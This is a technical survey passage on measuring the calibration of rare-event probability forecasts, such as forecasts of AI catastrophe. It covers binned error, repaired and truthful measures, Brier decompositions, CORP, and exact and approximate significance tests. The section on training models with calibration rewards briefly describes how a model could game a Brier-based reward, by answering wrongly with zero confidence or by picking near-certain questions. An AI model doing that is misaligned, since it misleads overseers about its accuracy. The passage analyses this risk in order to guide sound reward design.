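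A now has the lowest expected error in every row, but its lead shrinks as the number of bins grows. C's error is six times A's with one bin and only 5% higher with a hundred. The noise is 4.98 in every row, but the effect of C's five missed expected events depends on the binning. With one bin, they add 5² = 25 to the error, while with ten bins that each miss 0.5, they add only 10 × 0.5² = 2.5.

A single record can still give a misleading ranking. Because the three forecasters share the same bins, any clustering of the events adds the same amount to each forecaster's error, so their ranking depends only on how many events occur. A ranks first if there are three or more events, as in the record with five, and last if there are two or fewer, which happens about 12% of the time. These rankings stay the same with more or fewer equal bins.

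Analysts usually sort each forecaster's answers separately, so it matters again which events share a bin. Two events in the same bin add 2 millionths more to the error than two events in different bins. This difference is eight times A's average lead over C with a hundred bins, so meaningless differences between A's forecasts could decide the ranking.

### Averaging over the boundary

A single bin gives A its largest lead, but the measure is then not sound, because opposite errors cancel. With one bin, the fourth forecaster, who swaps risks of 0.1% and 0.9%, has the same expected error as an honest one. To avoid this, Hartline and colleagues propose the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). ATB splits the forecasts into two bins at a boundary between 0 and 100%, computes the repaired error, and averages that error over all possible boundaries. It is truthful because it is a case of the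 repaired measure, and Hartline and colleagues prove that it is also complete and sound.

The proof of soundness relates ATB to two other measures. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. The second, the smooth calibration error, is the largest possible average of w(f)·(f − y), where the weight w lies between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the forecast f.

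Both avoid the sudden jump in ECE that a small change in forecasts can cause. Suppose the answer to one question is yes and the answer to another is no. Forecasting 50% for both is perfectly calibrated. Forecasting 50.1% for the yes and 49.9% for the no raises ECE from zero to 49.9% if only identical forecasts share a bin. Błasiok and colleagues show that with equal-width bins, ECE is zero if the number of bins is odd and about 50% if it is even.

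For rare events, though, ATB is hardly better than a single bin. The random boundary falls between 0.1% and 0.9% only 0.8% of the time, so on a thousand questions the fourth forecaster's expected ATB is 5.2 millionths, compared with 5.0 millionths for an honest forecaster. It would take about 19,000 questions, with nearly 100 events, for the misreporting to add as much to the expected ATB as noise does. The smooth calibration error is also insensitive, because its weight can change by only 0.008 between the two forecasts. The fourth forecaster's true smooth calibration error is about 0.003 percentage points, although every forecast is wrong by 0.8 points and the distance from calibration is 0.4 points.

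An analyst who expects small probabilities could draw the boundary between 0 and 1% instead. The measure would still be truthful, because the analyst would choose the range without using the outcomes. The fourth forecaster's expected error would rise to about 31 millionths.

### Model rankings that change with the bins

Lu and colleagues extend the repair to predictions with more than two possible answers and test whether it makes rankings of models less dependent on the number of bins. They trained a small image classifier 40 times on different amounts of data, saved versions during training, and ranked these versions by calibration error on 5,000 test images.

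Under the usual ECE for the model's top answer, the rankings with 5 and with 2,000 bins had a correlation of −0.285, so they tended to run in opposite directions. The correlation was 0.895 for a repaired measure that checks each possible answer separately, but only 0.272 for a repaired measure that checks the top answer alone, although that measure is also truthful. Across nine kinds of classifier, the usual ECE was more stable, with a correlation of 0.624, but this was still below the 0.907 for the repaired measure that checks every answer.

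This stability arises partly because the repaired measure captures something besides calibration. If a forecaster is calibrated, its expected repaired error for yes/no questions is exactly its expected Brier score divided by the number of questions. For A, an expected Brier score of 0.004975 divided by 1,000 questions gives 4.98 millionths. Among well-calibrated models, the repaired measure therefore gives lower values to those that discriminate better. This helps in choosing a model, but a lower value need not mean better calibration. Lu and colleagues also caution that their guarantees about rankings may not hold for badly calibrated predictors, which can include language models after fine-tuning.

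### Forecasts made one at a time

The repaired measure is truthful when the forecaster commits to every answer before learning any outcome. But forecasters of AI risk often answer questions year after year, and they can use later answers to improve their earlier calibration record. Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with blocks of three questions: a fair coin toss, an event that cannot happen and an event that is certain. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Luck in the coin tosses gives it an expected ECE of about 0.7% over 999 questions.

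A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the coin toss, then looks at the result. It says 50% again on the impossible event if the toss was a yes, or on the certain event if it was a no. Exactly half of the events it gives 50% then happen, so its ECE is zero. The trick takes longer with rare events. A forecaster that has seen one event too many among its 0.5% forecasts can offset the surplus by also saying 0.5% about 200 events that it considers impossible.

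Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure can entirely remove the incentive to misreport, even if outcomes are independent. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) ruled out exact truthfulness only for measures that also limit the losses of people who act on the forecasts.

This is easiest to see for a measure that ignores the order of the questions. Suppose n coin tosses are followed by n certain events. In rare cases, every toss comes up no. An honest forecaster then switches to 100% for the certain events, so none of its 50% forecasts come true. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% looks perfectly calibrated, because half of its forecasts come true. For large n, a complete and sound measure must give the second forecaster a lower error. If the two forecasters behave identically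 in all other cases, the dishonest one has the lower expected error.

For measures that depend on order, the proof starts with a calibrated record and changes it one question at a time until it is miscalibrated. Since the expected error is higher at the end than at the start, it must rise at some step. Gokul and colleagues turn that step into a forecasting problem in which the honest answer has a higher expected error than a dishonest one.

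The guaranteed gain can be tiny. For T questions about an event of probability q, the gain is at least (1 − q)^(T−1)/(qT) times the difference in expected error between the calibrated and miscalibrated records. With 1,000 coin tosses, that factor is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. With 1,000 questions and q = 0.5%, it is about 0.0013, because a long run without an event is much more likely.

A calibration measure can be approximately truthful. Haghtalab and colleagues compute the smooth calibration error on random subsets of the questions, so a forecaster can't be sure which past errors to offset. Honest forecasts then have an error within a constant factor of the lowest achievable. Gokul and colleagues get much closer to exact truthfulness by subtracting an allowance for noise from the smooth calibration error, replacing negative results with zero, and adding a small multiple of the Brier score.

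However, their allowance is too large for rare events. For 1,000 questions it exceeds 3 percentage points, while C's whole error on the record with five events is 0.5 points. The calibration part is therefore zero for A, B and C, and only the Brier score distinguishes them. It would take more than 40,000 questions to bring the allowance below 0.5 points.

### Selecting and training models on ECE

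An analyst who selects the model with the lowest ECE can get the same result without intending to deceive anyone. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, demonstrate this with an image classifier that was right 85% of the time. They replaced all its confidence figures with a single number, its accuracy on 10,000 other images. This reduced ECE from 9.42% to 0.18%, while temperature scaling, a standard correction, reduced it only to 2.59%.

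The classifier's accuracy did not change, so anyone comparing the two versions by accuracy and ECE would have picked the one whose confidence carried no information about individual images. The Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275, and the logarithmic score more than doubled. Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend always reporting a proper score alongside ECE.

The danger is more direct when developers train a model on a calibration reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a reward based on the absolute gap between a language model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. This reward is not a proper score, so a model trained on it need not become calibrated.

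Even a proper score can fail if the model also chooses the answer that its confidence refers to. Under the Brier score alone, a model can give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and receive a perfect score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with a calibration reward. With one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty, a model that has probability p of being right, and says so, expects

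p − p(1 − p) = p².

This expected score rises with p, so a model always does best by trying to answer correctly. But Tan and colleagues show that the incentive to answer wrongly returns if the Brier penalty has more weight than the point for correctness. A model that forecasts catastrophes does not choose their outcomes, but if it can choose which questions to answer, it could similarly improve its average Brier score by picking questions whose outcomes are nearly certain.

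## Do reliability diagrams and the Murphy decomposition avoid the binning problem?

Classical reliability diagrams and the classical Murphy decomposition don't avoid the binning problem, because both group the forecasts, as ECE does. They show more than ECE, such as whether a forecaster's probabilities are too high in one range and too low in another, but the analyst still has to choose the groups. A newer method called CORP determines the groups from the data, so the analyst no longer has to make an arbitrary choice, but the results are still noisy when there are few events.

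### Reliability diagrams

To draw a reliability diagram, the analyst sorts the forecasts into bins and plots one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the forecasts in that bin were too low, and a point below it means they were too high. ECE is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

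Dimitriadis and colleagues, who developed CORP, show how unstable these diagrams can be. They plotted 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams look drastically different. The one with 10 bins, for example, has a sharp spike at forecasts of about 25%. Wet and dry days were almost equally common, so the instability was not caused by a shortage of events.

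Rare events make the diagram harder to read as well as less stable. On axes that run from 0 to 100%, forecasters A, B and C (who say about 0.5%, about 0.05% and exactly 0%) would all appear as dots in the bottom left corner. Enlarging the corner doesn't help much. If there are ten equal-mass bins and the five events fall in different bins, A's diagram has five points at a height of 0% and five at 1%, but none at the true probability of 0.5%.

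### The Murphy decomposition

Murphy (1973) split the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. His derivation was long, but Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short one that compares three sets of forecasts:

- the original forecasts, with Brier score S
- recalibrated forecasts, which replace each forecast with the observed frequency in its group, with Brier score S_cal
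- the base rate, stated every time, with Brier score S_base.

Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

S = (S − S_cal) − (S_base − S_cal) + S_base.

These three parts are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. To see what they measure, suppose that all n_m forecasts in group m equal p_m and that the event happened in a share ȳ_m of them. The average of (p_m − y)² within the group is

(p_m − ȳ_m)² + ȳ_m(1 − ȳ_m),

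because the deviations of y from ȳ_m add up to zero, which removes the cross term. For the recalibrated forecasts only ȳ_m(1 − ȳ_m) remains, and for the base rate ȳ the first term becomes (ȳ − ȳ_m)². Subtracting and averaging over the groups gives

reliability = Σ(n_m/N)(p_m − ȳ_m)²

resolution = Σ(n_m/N)(ȳ_m − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ).

Reliability is ECE with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Despite its name, a low value is good. Resolution measures how much the event frequency varies between groups, and a high value lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

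The next table applies the formulas to the record with five events, treating each forecaster's answers as one group. The figures are in millionths.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.5%) | 0 | 0 | 4,975 | 4,975 |
| B (0.05%) | 20 | 0 | 4,975 | 4,995 |
| C (0%) | 25 | 0 | 4,975 | 5,000 |

B's tenfold understatement of the risk adds about 0.00002 to the reliability term, while the uncertainty term is about 0.005. The reliability term ranks the forecasts correctly, but, as with ECE, overestimates and underestimates within a single group offset each other.

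With ten equal-mass bins of 100 questions each, the observed frequency in a bin has a variance of p(1 − p)/100, or about 0.00005 when p is 0.5%. Although A is perfectly calibrated, chance alone gives it an expected reliability term of that size, which is two and a half times B's real miscalibration.

Because the gaps are squared and the bins are equal in size, this noise is the same for everyone. A still has the best average score, 50 millionths, compared with 70 for B and 75 for C. But if the analyst sorts A's and C's answers separately and breaks C's ties at random, A scores worse than C in about one in ten records with five events.

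Grouping forecasts by their exact values instead of binning them does not solve the problem. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, point out that if no two forecasts are equal, each group holds one outcome and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Reliability then equals the Brier score, and resolution reaches its maximum, which is equal to uncertainty. A would appear to have terrible calibration and perfect discrimination, when the reverse is true.

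### Correcting the components for noise

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the usual formulas overestimate reliability and underestimate uncertainty, while the error in resolution can go either way. Their correction estimates how much noise has added to the reliability term and subtracts it. As Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes it, a bin with n forecasts and e events contributes

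e(n − e)/[n(n − 1)]

to a sum over bins, which the analyst then divides by N.

Suppose that the five events fall into five of the ten bins. Before correction, reliability is 25 millionths for A, 45 for B and 50 for C. Each bin with an event contributes 0.01 to the sum, so the correction is 0.05/1,000, or 50 millionths. The corrected figures are −25, −5 and 0. True reliability can't be negative, but if the analyst raises negative values to zero, all three forecasters appear perfectly calibrated. If the analyst keeps the negative values, the corrected figures average 0, 20 and 25 over many records, which are the true values.

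The correction only works for bins with at least two forecasts, and Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be unbiased in general. If a bin has a single forecast f, an estimator can return one number if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its average is a straight line when plotted against the true probability p. The squared error (f − p)² is a curve, and no straight line matches it for every p.

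Siegert also estimates how uncertain the corrected components are. In one application, a simple statistical model forecast whether the next day's maximum temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal norm. Over ten years, with ten equal-width bins, the correction reduced the reliability component from 0.00091 to 0.00041. The standard error of the corrected figure was about 0.00045, larger than the figure itself, even though the record contained about 600 events.

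The bias also exaggerates how much a forecaster could gain from recalibration. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) shows that the empirical decomposition is too optimistic about the best score that recalibration could achieve. This happens because the analyst uses the same outcomes to recalibrate the forecasts and to score them.

### Variation within bins

Murphy's formulas assume that all the forecasts in a group are equal. If the analyst puts different forecasts in one bin and uses their average, the three components no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that two terms are missing:

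Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + WBV − WBC.

WBV is the within-bin variance, the average squared distance between each forecast and the average forecast in its bin. WBC is twice the within-bin covariance between forecasts and outcomes, and it is positive if events within a bin happened more often when the forecast was higher. In a test on 4,928 forecasts of whether the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, leaving out these terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% with few bins.

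These terms can reveal errors that a wide bin hides. The fourth forecaster gives 0.9% to questions with a risk of 0.1%, and 0.1% to questions with a risk of 0.9%. With one bin, reliability and resolution are both zero if outcomes match their true frequencies. WBV is 16 millionths and WBC is −32 millionths. Because WBC is subtracted, the two terms add 48 millionths to the Brier score. A forecaster who gave each question its true risk would have the same WBV but a WBC of +32 millionths, and its score would be 16 millionths below the uncertainty term.

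Analysts disagree about where to put this remainder. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution, which would give the fourth forecaster a resolution of −48 millionths. Siegert's version, which uses score differences, includes it in reliability, which would be +48 millionths. In both versions, the total no longer depends on the bins, but the division between calibration and discrimination still does.

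### How CORP chooses the groups

CORP stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It assumes that events with higher forecasts are at least as likely to happen as events with lower ones, and fits the non-decreasing curve closest to the outcomes. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and treat each distinct value as a group, with its observed event frequency.
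2. Wherever a group has a higher frequency than the next one, merge the two and calculate their joint frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.

Suppose 20 different forecasts are sorted, with events at positions 12 and 19. Positions 1 to 11 all have a frequency of 0, so they need no correction. The frequency falls from 1 at position 12 to 0 at position 13, so the algorithm merges the two at 1/2. Position 14 is also 0, so it joins the group and lowers the group's frequency to 1/3. The group grows in this way through position 18, where it has one event in seven forecasts. The frequency falls again from 1 at position 19 to 0 at position 20, so those two merge at 1/2. The final levels are 0 for the first 11 forecasts, 1/7 for the next seven and 1/2 for the last two.

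The CORP reliability diagram plots these levels against the original forecasts. Its flat stretches are the bins, and two analysts with the same data will get the same bins. No other non-decreasing recalibration would score better on the data under any proper scoring rule.

The levels also serve as the recalibrated forecasts in Siegert's formula. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the resulting components miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. None can be negative, and miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty exactly equals the original score. In Niamey, the European centre's raw forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate, because their miscalibration (0.066) exceeded their discrimination (0.044). The best forecasts, from a statistical model, scored 0.206, with a discrimination of 0.056 and a miscalibration of 0.017.

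CORP also handles the fourth forecaster sensibly. Murphy's resolution ignores direction, so with two groups it gives this forecaster 16 millionths for separating the questions, even though the forecaster ranks them backwards. CORP merges the two groups because their frequencies are in the wrong order, and reports a discrimination of zero and a miscalibration of 48 millionths. CORP assumes a monotone relationship, and Prati and Johari note that if the true relationship isn't monotone, CORP moves part of the error out of miscalibration by reporting less discrimination.

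In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that CORP estimated event probabilities more accurately than fixed or equal-mass bins at every sample size they tried. But the average base rate was about 19% or higher in every simulated data set, so the simulations provide little evidence about records with five events.

### CORP with few events

Only one level of the fitted curve can be zero, and every other level must include at least one event. A record with k events therefore has at most k + 1 levels, however many forecasts it contains. With no events, the curve is a flat line at zero, and miscalibration is the average squared forecast, which is 0.000025 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C. C, who denies the risk, therefore gets a perfect score.

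When events do occur, the fitted curve follows the noise. In the example with 20 forecasts, suppose all the forecasts are very close to the 10% base rate and their tiny differences carry no information. The Brier score is 0.090 for the forecasts and 0.068 for the fitted levels. CORP therefore reports a miscalibration and a discrimination of 0.022 each, when both should be zero. If the forecaster had said exactly 10% every time, there would be a single group and both would be zero.

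For N distinct forecasts that are close to the observed base rate ȳ and carry no information, random ordering produces an average miscalibration of

[ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(N − 1)] × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

For 86 forecasts at Niamey's base rate, this would be about 0.012, not far below the 0.017 for the best forecasts there. For forecaster A, it is 32 millionths on the record with five events. The next table gives the averages for all three forecasters on such records, in millionths.

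| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (about 0.5%, all different) | 32 | 32 | 4,975 |
| B (about 0.05%, all different) | 53 | 32 | 4,995 |
| C (exactly 0%) | 25 | 0 | 5,000 |

On average, C has the lowest miscalibration. All its forecasts are equal, so CORP can't divide them, but it can overfit the meaningless differences between A's forecasts. A few extreme records account for much of A's average. If an event falls on A's single highest forecast, which happens once in 200 records, miscalibration is nearly 1,000 millionths. Still, A does worse than C in roughly a quarter of records.

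Rounding A's forecasts to 0.5% and B's to 0.05% would restore the right order, with miscalibrations of 0, 20 and 25, but choosing the rounding is another way of choosing bins.

The combined score doesn't have this problem. Dimitriadis and colleagues later proposed plotting each forecaster's discrimination against its miscalibration, with diagonal lines joining points that have the same total score. Noise adds equally to both of A's components, so it moves A along one of these lines without changing its score. A still scores the same as the base rate, and B and C score slightly worse. The plot therefore shows the correct order for three forecasters with no discrimination, which the miscalibration figures alone do not.

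Another way to limit the noise is to separate the overall bias from the rest of the miscalibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) splits miscalibration into the part that adding a constant to every forecast would remove and the part that would remain. For the Brier score, the first part is the squared difference between the average forecast and the base rate. It is 0 for A, 20 millionths for B and 25 millionths for C. The remaining 32 millionths for A and B are all noise. Comparing the average forecast with the base rate uses the five events together, but it again puts all the forecasts in a single bin, and the fourth forecaster would pass.

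Larger samples reduce the bias, but its direction can depend on the formula. In an insurance example in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), the true miscalibration was 1.227. Two formulas that agree for an unlimited population gave 0.993 and 1.259 with the isotonic curve fitted and evaluated on the same sample. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses CORP to describe the errors of AI classifiers, but keeps the Brier score on new data as its main result because the CORP fit can be optimistic. It also compares the components only within a data set, since the uncertainty component changes with the base rate.

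### Bands around the curve

Dimitriadis and colleagues offer two ways to show how much of a CORP curve might be noise. The first is a consistency band around the diagonal. To draw it, the analyst assumes that the forecasts are correct, simulates many sets of outcomes from them, fits a curve to each set and marks the range that contains, say, 90% of the curves at each forecast value. If the curve fitted to the actual outcomes leaves the band, that is evidence of miscalibration. The second is a confidence band around the fitted curve, which is meant to contain the true event probabilities. For this band, the analyst simulates outcomes from the recalibrated probabilities.

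The confidence band fails where the fitted curve is zero. Events simulated with zero probability never happen, so every simulated curve is zero there and the band has no width. If the record contained no events, the band would make it look as if the risk were known to be exactly zero. Consistency bands avoid this because they are simulated from the original forecasts, although C's 0% forecasts would also produce a band with no width. A single event would then put the fitted curve outside the band, and rightly so, because a 0% forecast rules the event out. Both methods assume that the outcomes are independent, or at least exchangeable.

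Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, constructed a confidence band that is valid for any sample size, provided that the true curve never falls. They calculated exact binomial limits for every run of consecutive forecasts. Because each event in a run is at least as likely as the one with the lowest forecast, the run's upper limit also applies to that forecast and everything below it. Likewise, the lower limit applies to the highest forecast and everything above it. The band uses the tightest limits from all the runs.

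With N distinct forecasts there are N² + N limits, and the method divides the permitted error rate among them. This makes the band wide when events are rare. If none of 1,000 distinct forecasts comes true, the 95% band still reaches 1.7% at the lowest forecast, and higher elsewhere. If the 1,000 forecasts are identical, it reaches only 0.37%. With five events, the band for distinct forecasts would almost always contain B's 0.05%, whereas the band for identical forecasts runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, which excludes both B and C. The result therefore again depends on whether the analyst rounds the forecasts.

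The paper recommends at least 5,000 observations. Its example uses a million births, about 8% of them with low birth weight. At a predicted risk of 5%, the band for the true risk runs from 4.6% to 6.7%.

The band also allows a reversed test. An ordinary test takes perfect calibration as its null hypothesis, so a failure to reject it may only mean that there were too few data. The example, with a million births, had the opposite problem, and the standard binned test rejected all three models. The reversed test takes as its null hypothesis that the true curve is more than some tolerance away from the diagonal. If the whole band lies within the tolerance, the analyst can reject that hypothesis and conclude that the forecasts are calibrated to within that tolerance.

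For rare events, the tolerance should be a ratio. C's denial would pass with a tolerance of one percentage point, because its error is only half a point. Suppose that a forecast of 0.5% is acceptable if the true probability is between half and twice that (0.25% to 1%). Even after rounding, A's band of 0.16% to 1.16% does not fit inside this range. The record can therefore be evidence against B and C, but it isn't enough to show that A is adequately calibrated.

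### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use a running total of outcome minus forecast instead of bins, and a plot of this total is also an alternative to the reliability diagram. The slope between any two points on the plot is the average miscalibration of the forecasts between them, so a steady rise means those forecasts were too low.

Besides the plot's greatest distance from zero, they propose its range, the difference between its highest and lowest points. The range equals the largest total error over any run of consecutive forecasts, so the analyst doesn't need to choose a run in advance. For a calibrated forecaster, the average range is about 1.6 standard errors of the final total, or 0.36 percentage points for A. On the record with five events, the final totals for B and C are both larger than this, at 0.45 and 0.5 points.

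C gains no advantage from giving identical forecasts, because its plot rises to 0.5 points whatever order the analyst puts them in. But the individual slopes are not informative. A's plot falls slowly between events and jumps by 0.1 points at each of the five events, so a steep rise may just mean that two events happened to be close together. With no events, A's plot falls steadily to −0.5 points while C's stays flat, so C does better here too.

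### Simpler curves and other scores

In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) replace the isotonic curve with a straight line, which is less likely to overfit because it has only an intercept and a slope. On records with five events, this would reduce A's average miscalibration from 32 millionths to 5, compared with 25 for both B and C. However, a line can't represent every kind of error, and their tests for comparing forecasters rely on large-sample theory.

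The choice of score matters too. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves that measures of miscalibration can disagree about which forecaster is worse, as proper scores can. If the true probability is 0.5%, a forecast of 0.05% has a lower miscalibration than a forecast of 1% under the Brier score (20 millionths against 25), but a higher one under the logarithmic score (0.0070 against 0.0015). CORP works with either score, so it removes the analyst's choice of bins but not the choice of score.

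*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) adds a component for information that the forecaster had but did not use. If half the questions carry a risk of 0.1% and half 0.9%, someone who always says 0.5% is calibrated, but their Brier score is on average 16 millionths worse than if they had given each question its true risk. No reliability diagram can show this loss. Measuring it requires the true probabilities or a much better model to stand in for them, and these are seldom available for catastrophic risks.

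Dimitriadis and Puke's financial example shows why the omission matters. They examined daily forecasts from 2008 to 2022 of the loss on a stock-index future that should be exceeded on only 1% of days. A method that used only the previous 250 days of data was the only one to pass the calibration test, but it had the worst overall score. The method with the best score failed the test because it had the highest miscalibration, 0.270 against 0.077 for the 250-day method, but its discrimination was more than three times as high. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration tests could therefore reject the most useful forecasts and accept ones that respond slowly to a crisis.

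## Which statistical tests of calibration remain valid with five events, or none?

A statistical test of calibration produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the stated probabilities were correct. The analyst rejects the forecasts if the p-value falls below a level chosen beforehand, usually 5%. A test is valid if the probability that it rejects calibrated forecasts is at most that level.

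An exact test of the number of events and tests that simulate outcomes from the forecasts are valid with five events or none, provided that the outcomes are independent. Tests based on e-values, a newer measure of evidence, also let the analyst check the record as often as they like. Most standard tests rely on large-sample approximations, which can be wrong by a factor of a million when the forecasts imply less than one expected event.

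### Counting the events

The simplest test compares the number of events observed with the number the forecasts imply. If the forecasts are correct and the outcomes are independent, the number of events observed has a Poisson-binomial distribution. *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data* (2013) defines this as the distribution of a sum of independent yes/no trials whose probabilities may differ.

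The analyst can compute it by adding one question at a time, starting from zero questions and zero events. If P(k) is the probability of k events so far and the next forecast is p, then

new P(k) = (1 − p)·P(k) + p·P(k − 1).

When all the forecasts are small, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer. The probability of k events is e^(−λ)·λᵏ/k!, where λ is the sum of the forecasts. Because only the sum matters, the tiny differences between A's forecasts have no effect, and the analyst does not have to choose bins or decide how to round.

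B's forecasts add up to 0.5. The probability of fewer than five events is e^(−0.5)·(1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0208 + 0.0026), or 0.99983, which leaves about 0.00017 for five or more.

| Forecaster | Events implied | Probability of five or more | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.5%) | 5 | 0.56 | 0.007 |
| B (0.05%) | 0.5 | 0.00017 | 0.61 |
| C (0%) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the record with five events, the test passes A, decisively rejects B, and also rejects C, with a p-value of exactly zero. As *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests* (2020) points out, a p-value can be exactly zero only if an outcome occurs that the forecaster had given zero probability.

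If none of the thousand events happened, the test would reject A and pass both B and C. All three results would be wrong, but the test would still be valid, because a record without events is rare if A is right and a 5% test allows for rare mistakes. With the error rate limited to 2.5% in each direction, the test rejects A after no events or at least 11, and B after at least three. Because the number of events is a whole number, the actual error rate is below 5%, at 2.0% if A is right and 1.4% if B is.

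Like ECE with a single bin, a test of the total count misses errors that cancel, so the fourth forecaster, who swaps risks of 0.1% and 0.9%, passes with five events. *T-Cal* (2022) describes a remedy for forecasters who use only a few distinct probabilities, which is to apply an exact binomial test to each probability separately and divide the permitted error rate among the tests (the Bonferroni correction).

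With two distinct probabilities, each test has a significance threshold of 2.5%. In about 92% of records with five events, at least four occur among the questions to which the fourth forecaster gave 0.1%. Its forecasts imply an average of 0.5 events among those questions and a probability of only 0.0017 for four or more, so the test rejects the forecasts.

This remedy fails when all the forecasts are different. A thousand separate tests would each have a limit of 0.00005, but a single event has a probability of 0.005 under A's forecasts and 0.0005 under B's, so the procedure could never reject either set of forecasts. The analyst would have to round or group the forecasts first.

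### Spiegelhalter's test

The normal approximation is a common shortcut for the total count. It divides the difference between the observed and implied number of events by its standard deviation, which is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p). For B this gives

z = (5 − 0.5)/0.707 = 6.4.

The normal approximation gives a value this high a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, while the exact probability is about 1 in 6,000. *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Data* warns that normal approximations generally understate the upper tail of the Poisson-binomial distribution, and here the error is a factor of more than a million. The verdict on B is the same either way, but anyone who combined the approximate p-value with other evidence would be badly misled.

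Spiegelhalter's test has the same problem. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, describe it as one of the most widely used formal tests of calibration in machine learning and clinical prediction. It compares the Brier score with its expected value for a calibrated forecaster. For one question the difference is

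(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p),

since y² equals y when y is 0 or 1. Adding up the questions and dividing by the standard deviation gives

z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √[Σ(1 − 2pᵢ)²·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

The test needs no bins. But if all the forecasts are equal, the factor 1 − 2p cancels and the statistic reduces to the z of the total count. B's z is again 6.4. For C, the denominator is zero and the statistic is undefined.

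For rare events, the weights 1 − 2p are all close to 1 even when the forecasts differ, so Spiegelhalter's test adds almost nothing to a simple count of events. The fourth forecaster's weights are 0.998 and 0.982. If the outcomes match their true frequencies, the test's z is about 0.03, which looks like excellent calibration.

### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test is the usual choice in medicine, and it does use bins. The analyst sorts the forecasts into groups, usually ten of equal size, and computes

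Ĉ = Σ (o_g − e_g)²/[n_g·p̄_g(1 − p̄_g)]

where o_g and e_g are the observed and expected numbers of events in group g, n_g is its size and p̄_g its average forecast. Each term is a squared gap divided by its approximate variance. If the forecasts are calibrated, Ĉ approximately follows a chi-square distribution. For forecasts that were not fitted to the same data, it has as many degrees of freedom as there are groups.

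*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) states that this approximation requires large enough expected counts in all the groups. The thousand-question record does not meet this condition, because with ten groups, A's forecasts imply half an event in each. A group with zero or one event contributes about 0.5 to Ĉ, but a group with two contributes 4.5 and a group with three contributes 12.6. The result therefore depends mostly on whether events happen to fall in the same group.

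If A is right, a test at the 5% level rejects it about 8% of the time with ten groups and 27% of the time with a hundred. For B, with ten groups of 100, five events in five different groups give a Ĉ of 90.5 and a chi-square p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. If B is right, the true probability of a value at least that high is about 0.0045.

The choice of groups matters even with plenty of data. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, examined predictions of credit card default for 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan. They tried 80 reasonable ways of forming the groups, and for one prediction method the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91.

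### Calibration intercept and slope

Another approach fits a line that corrects the forecasts. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)], and the model is

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the forecast.

Calibrated forecasts need no correction, so the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. The fourth forecaster has a true slope of −1 because the questions with higher forecasts have lower risks.

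With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept measures relative error, so it is more informative about rare events than ECE or the Brier score. B's intercept is 2.31, which means the odds of the event are about ten times (e^2.31) the odds B forecast. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of 4.2 to 24 times. The exact interval, based on the count of five events, is similar at 3.2 to 23.

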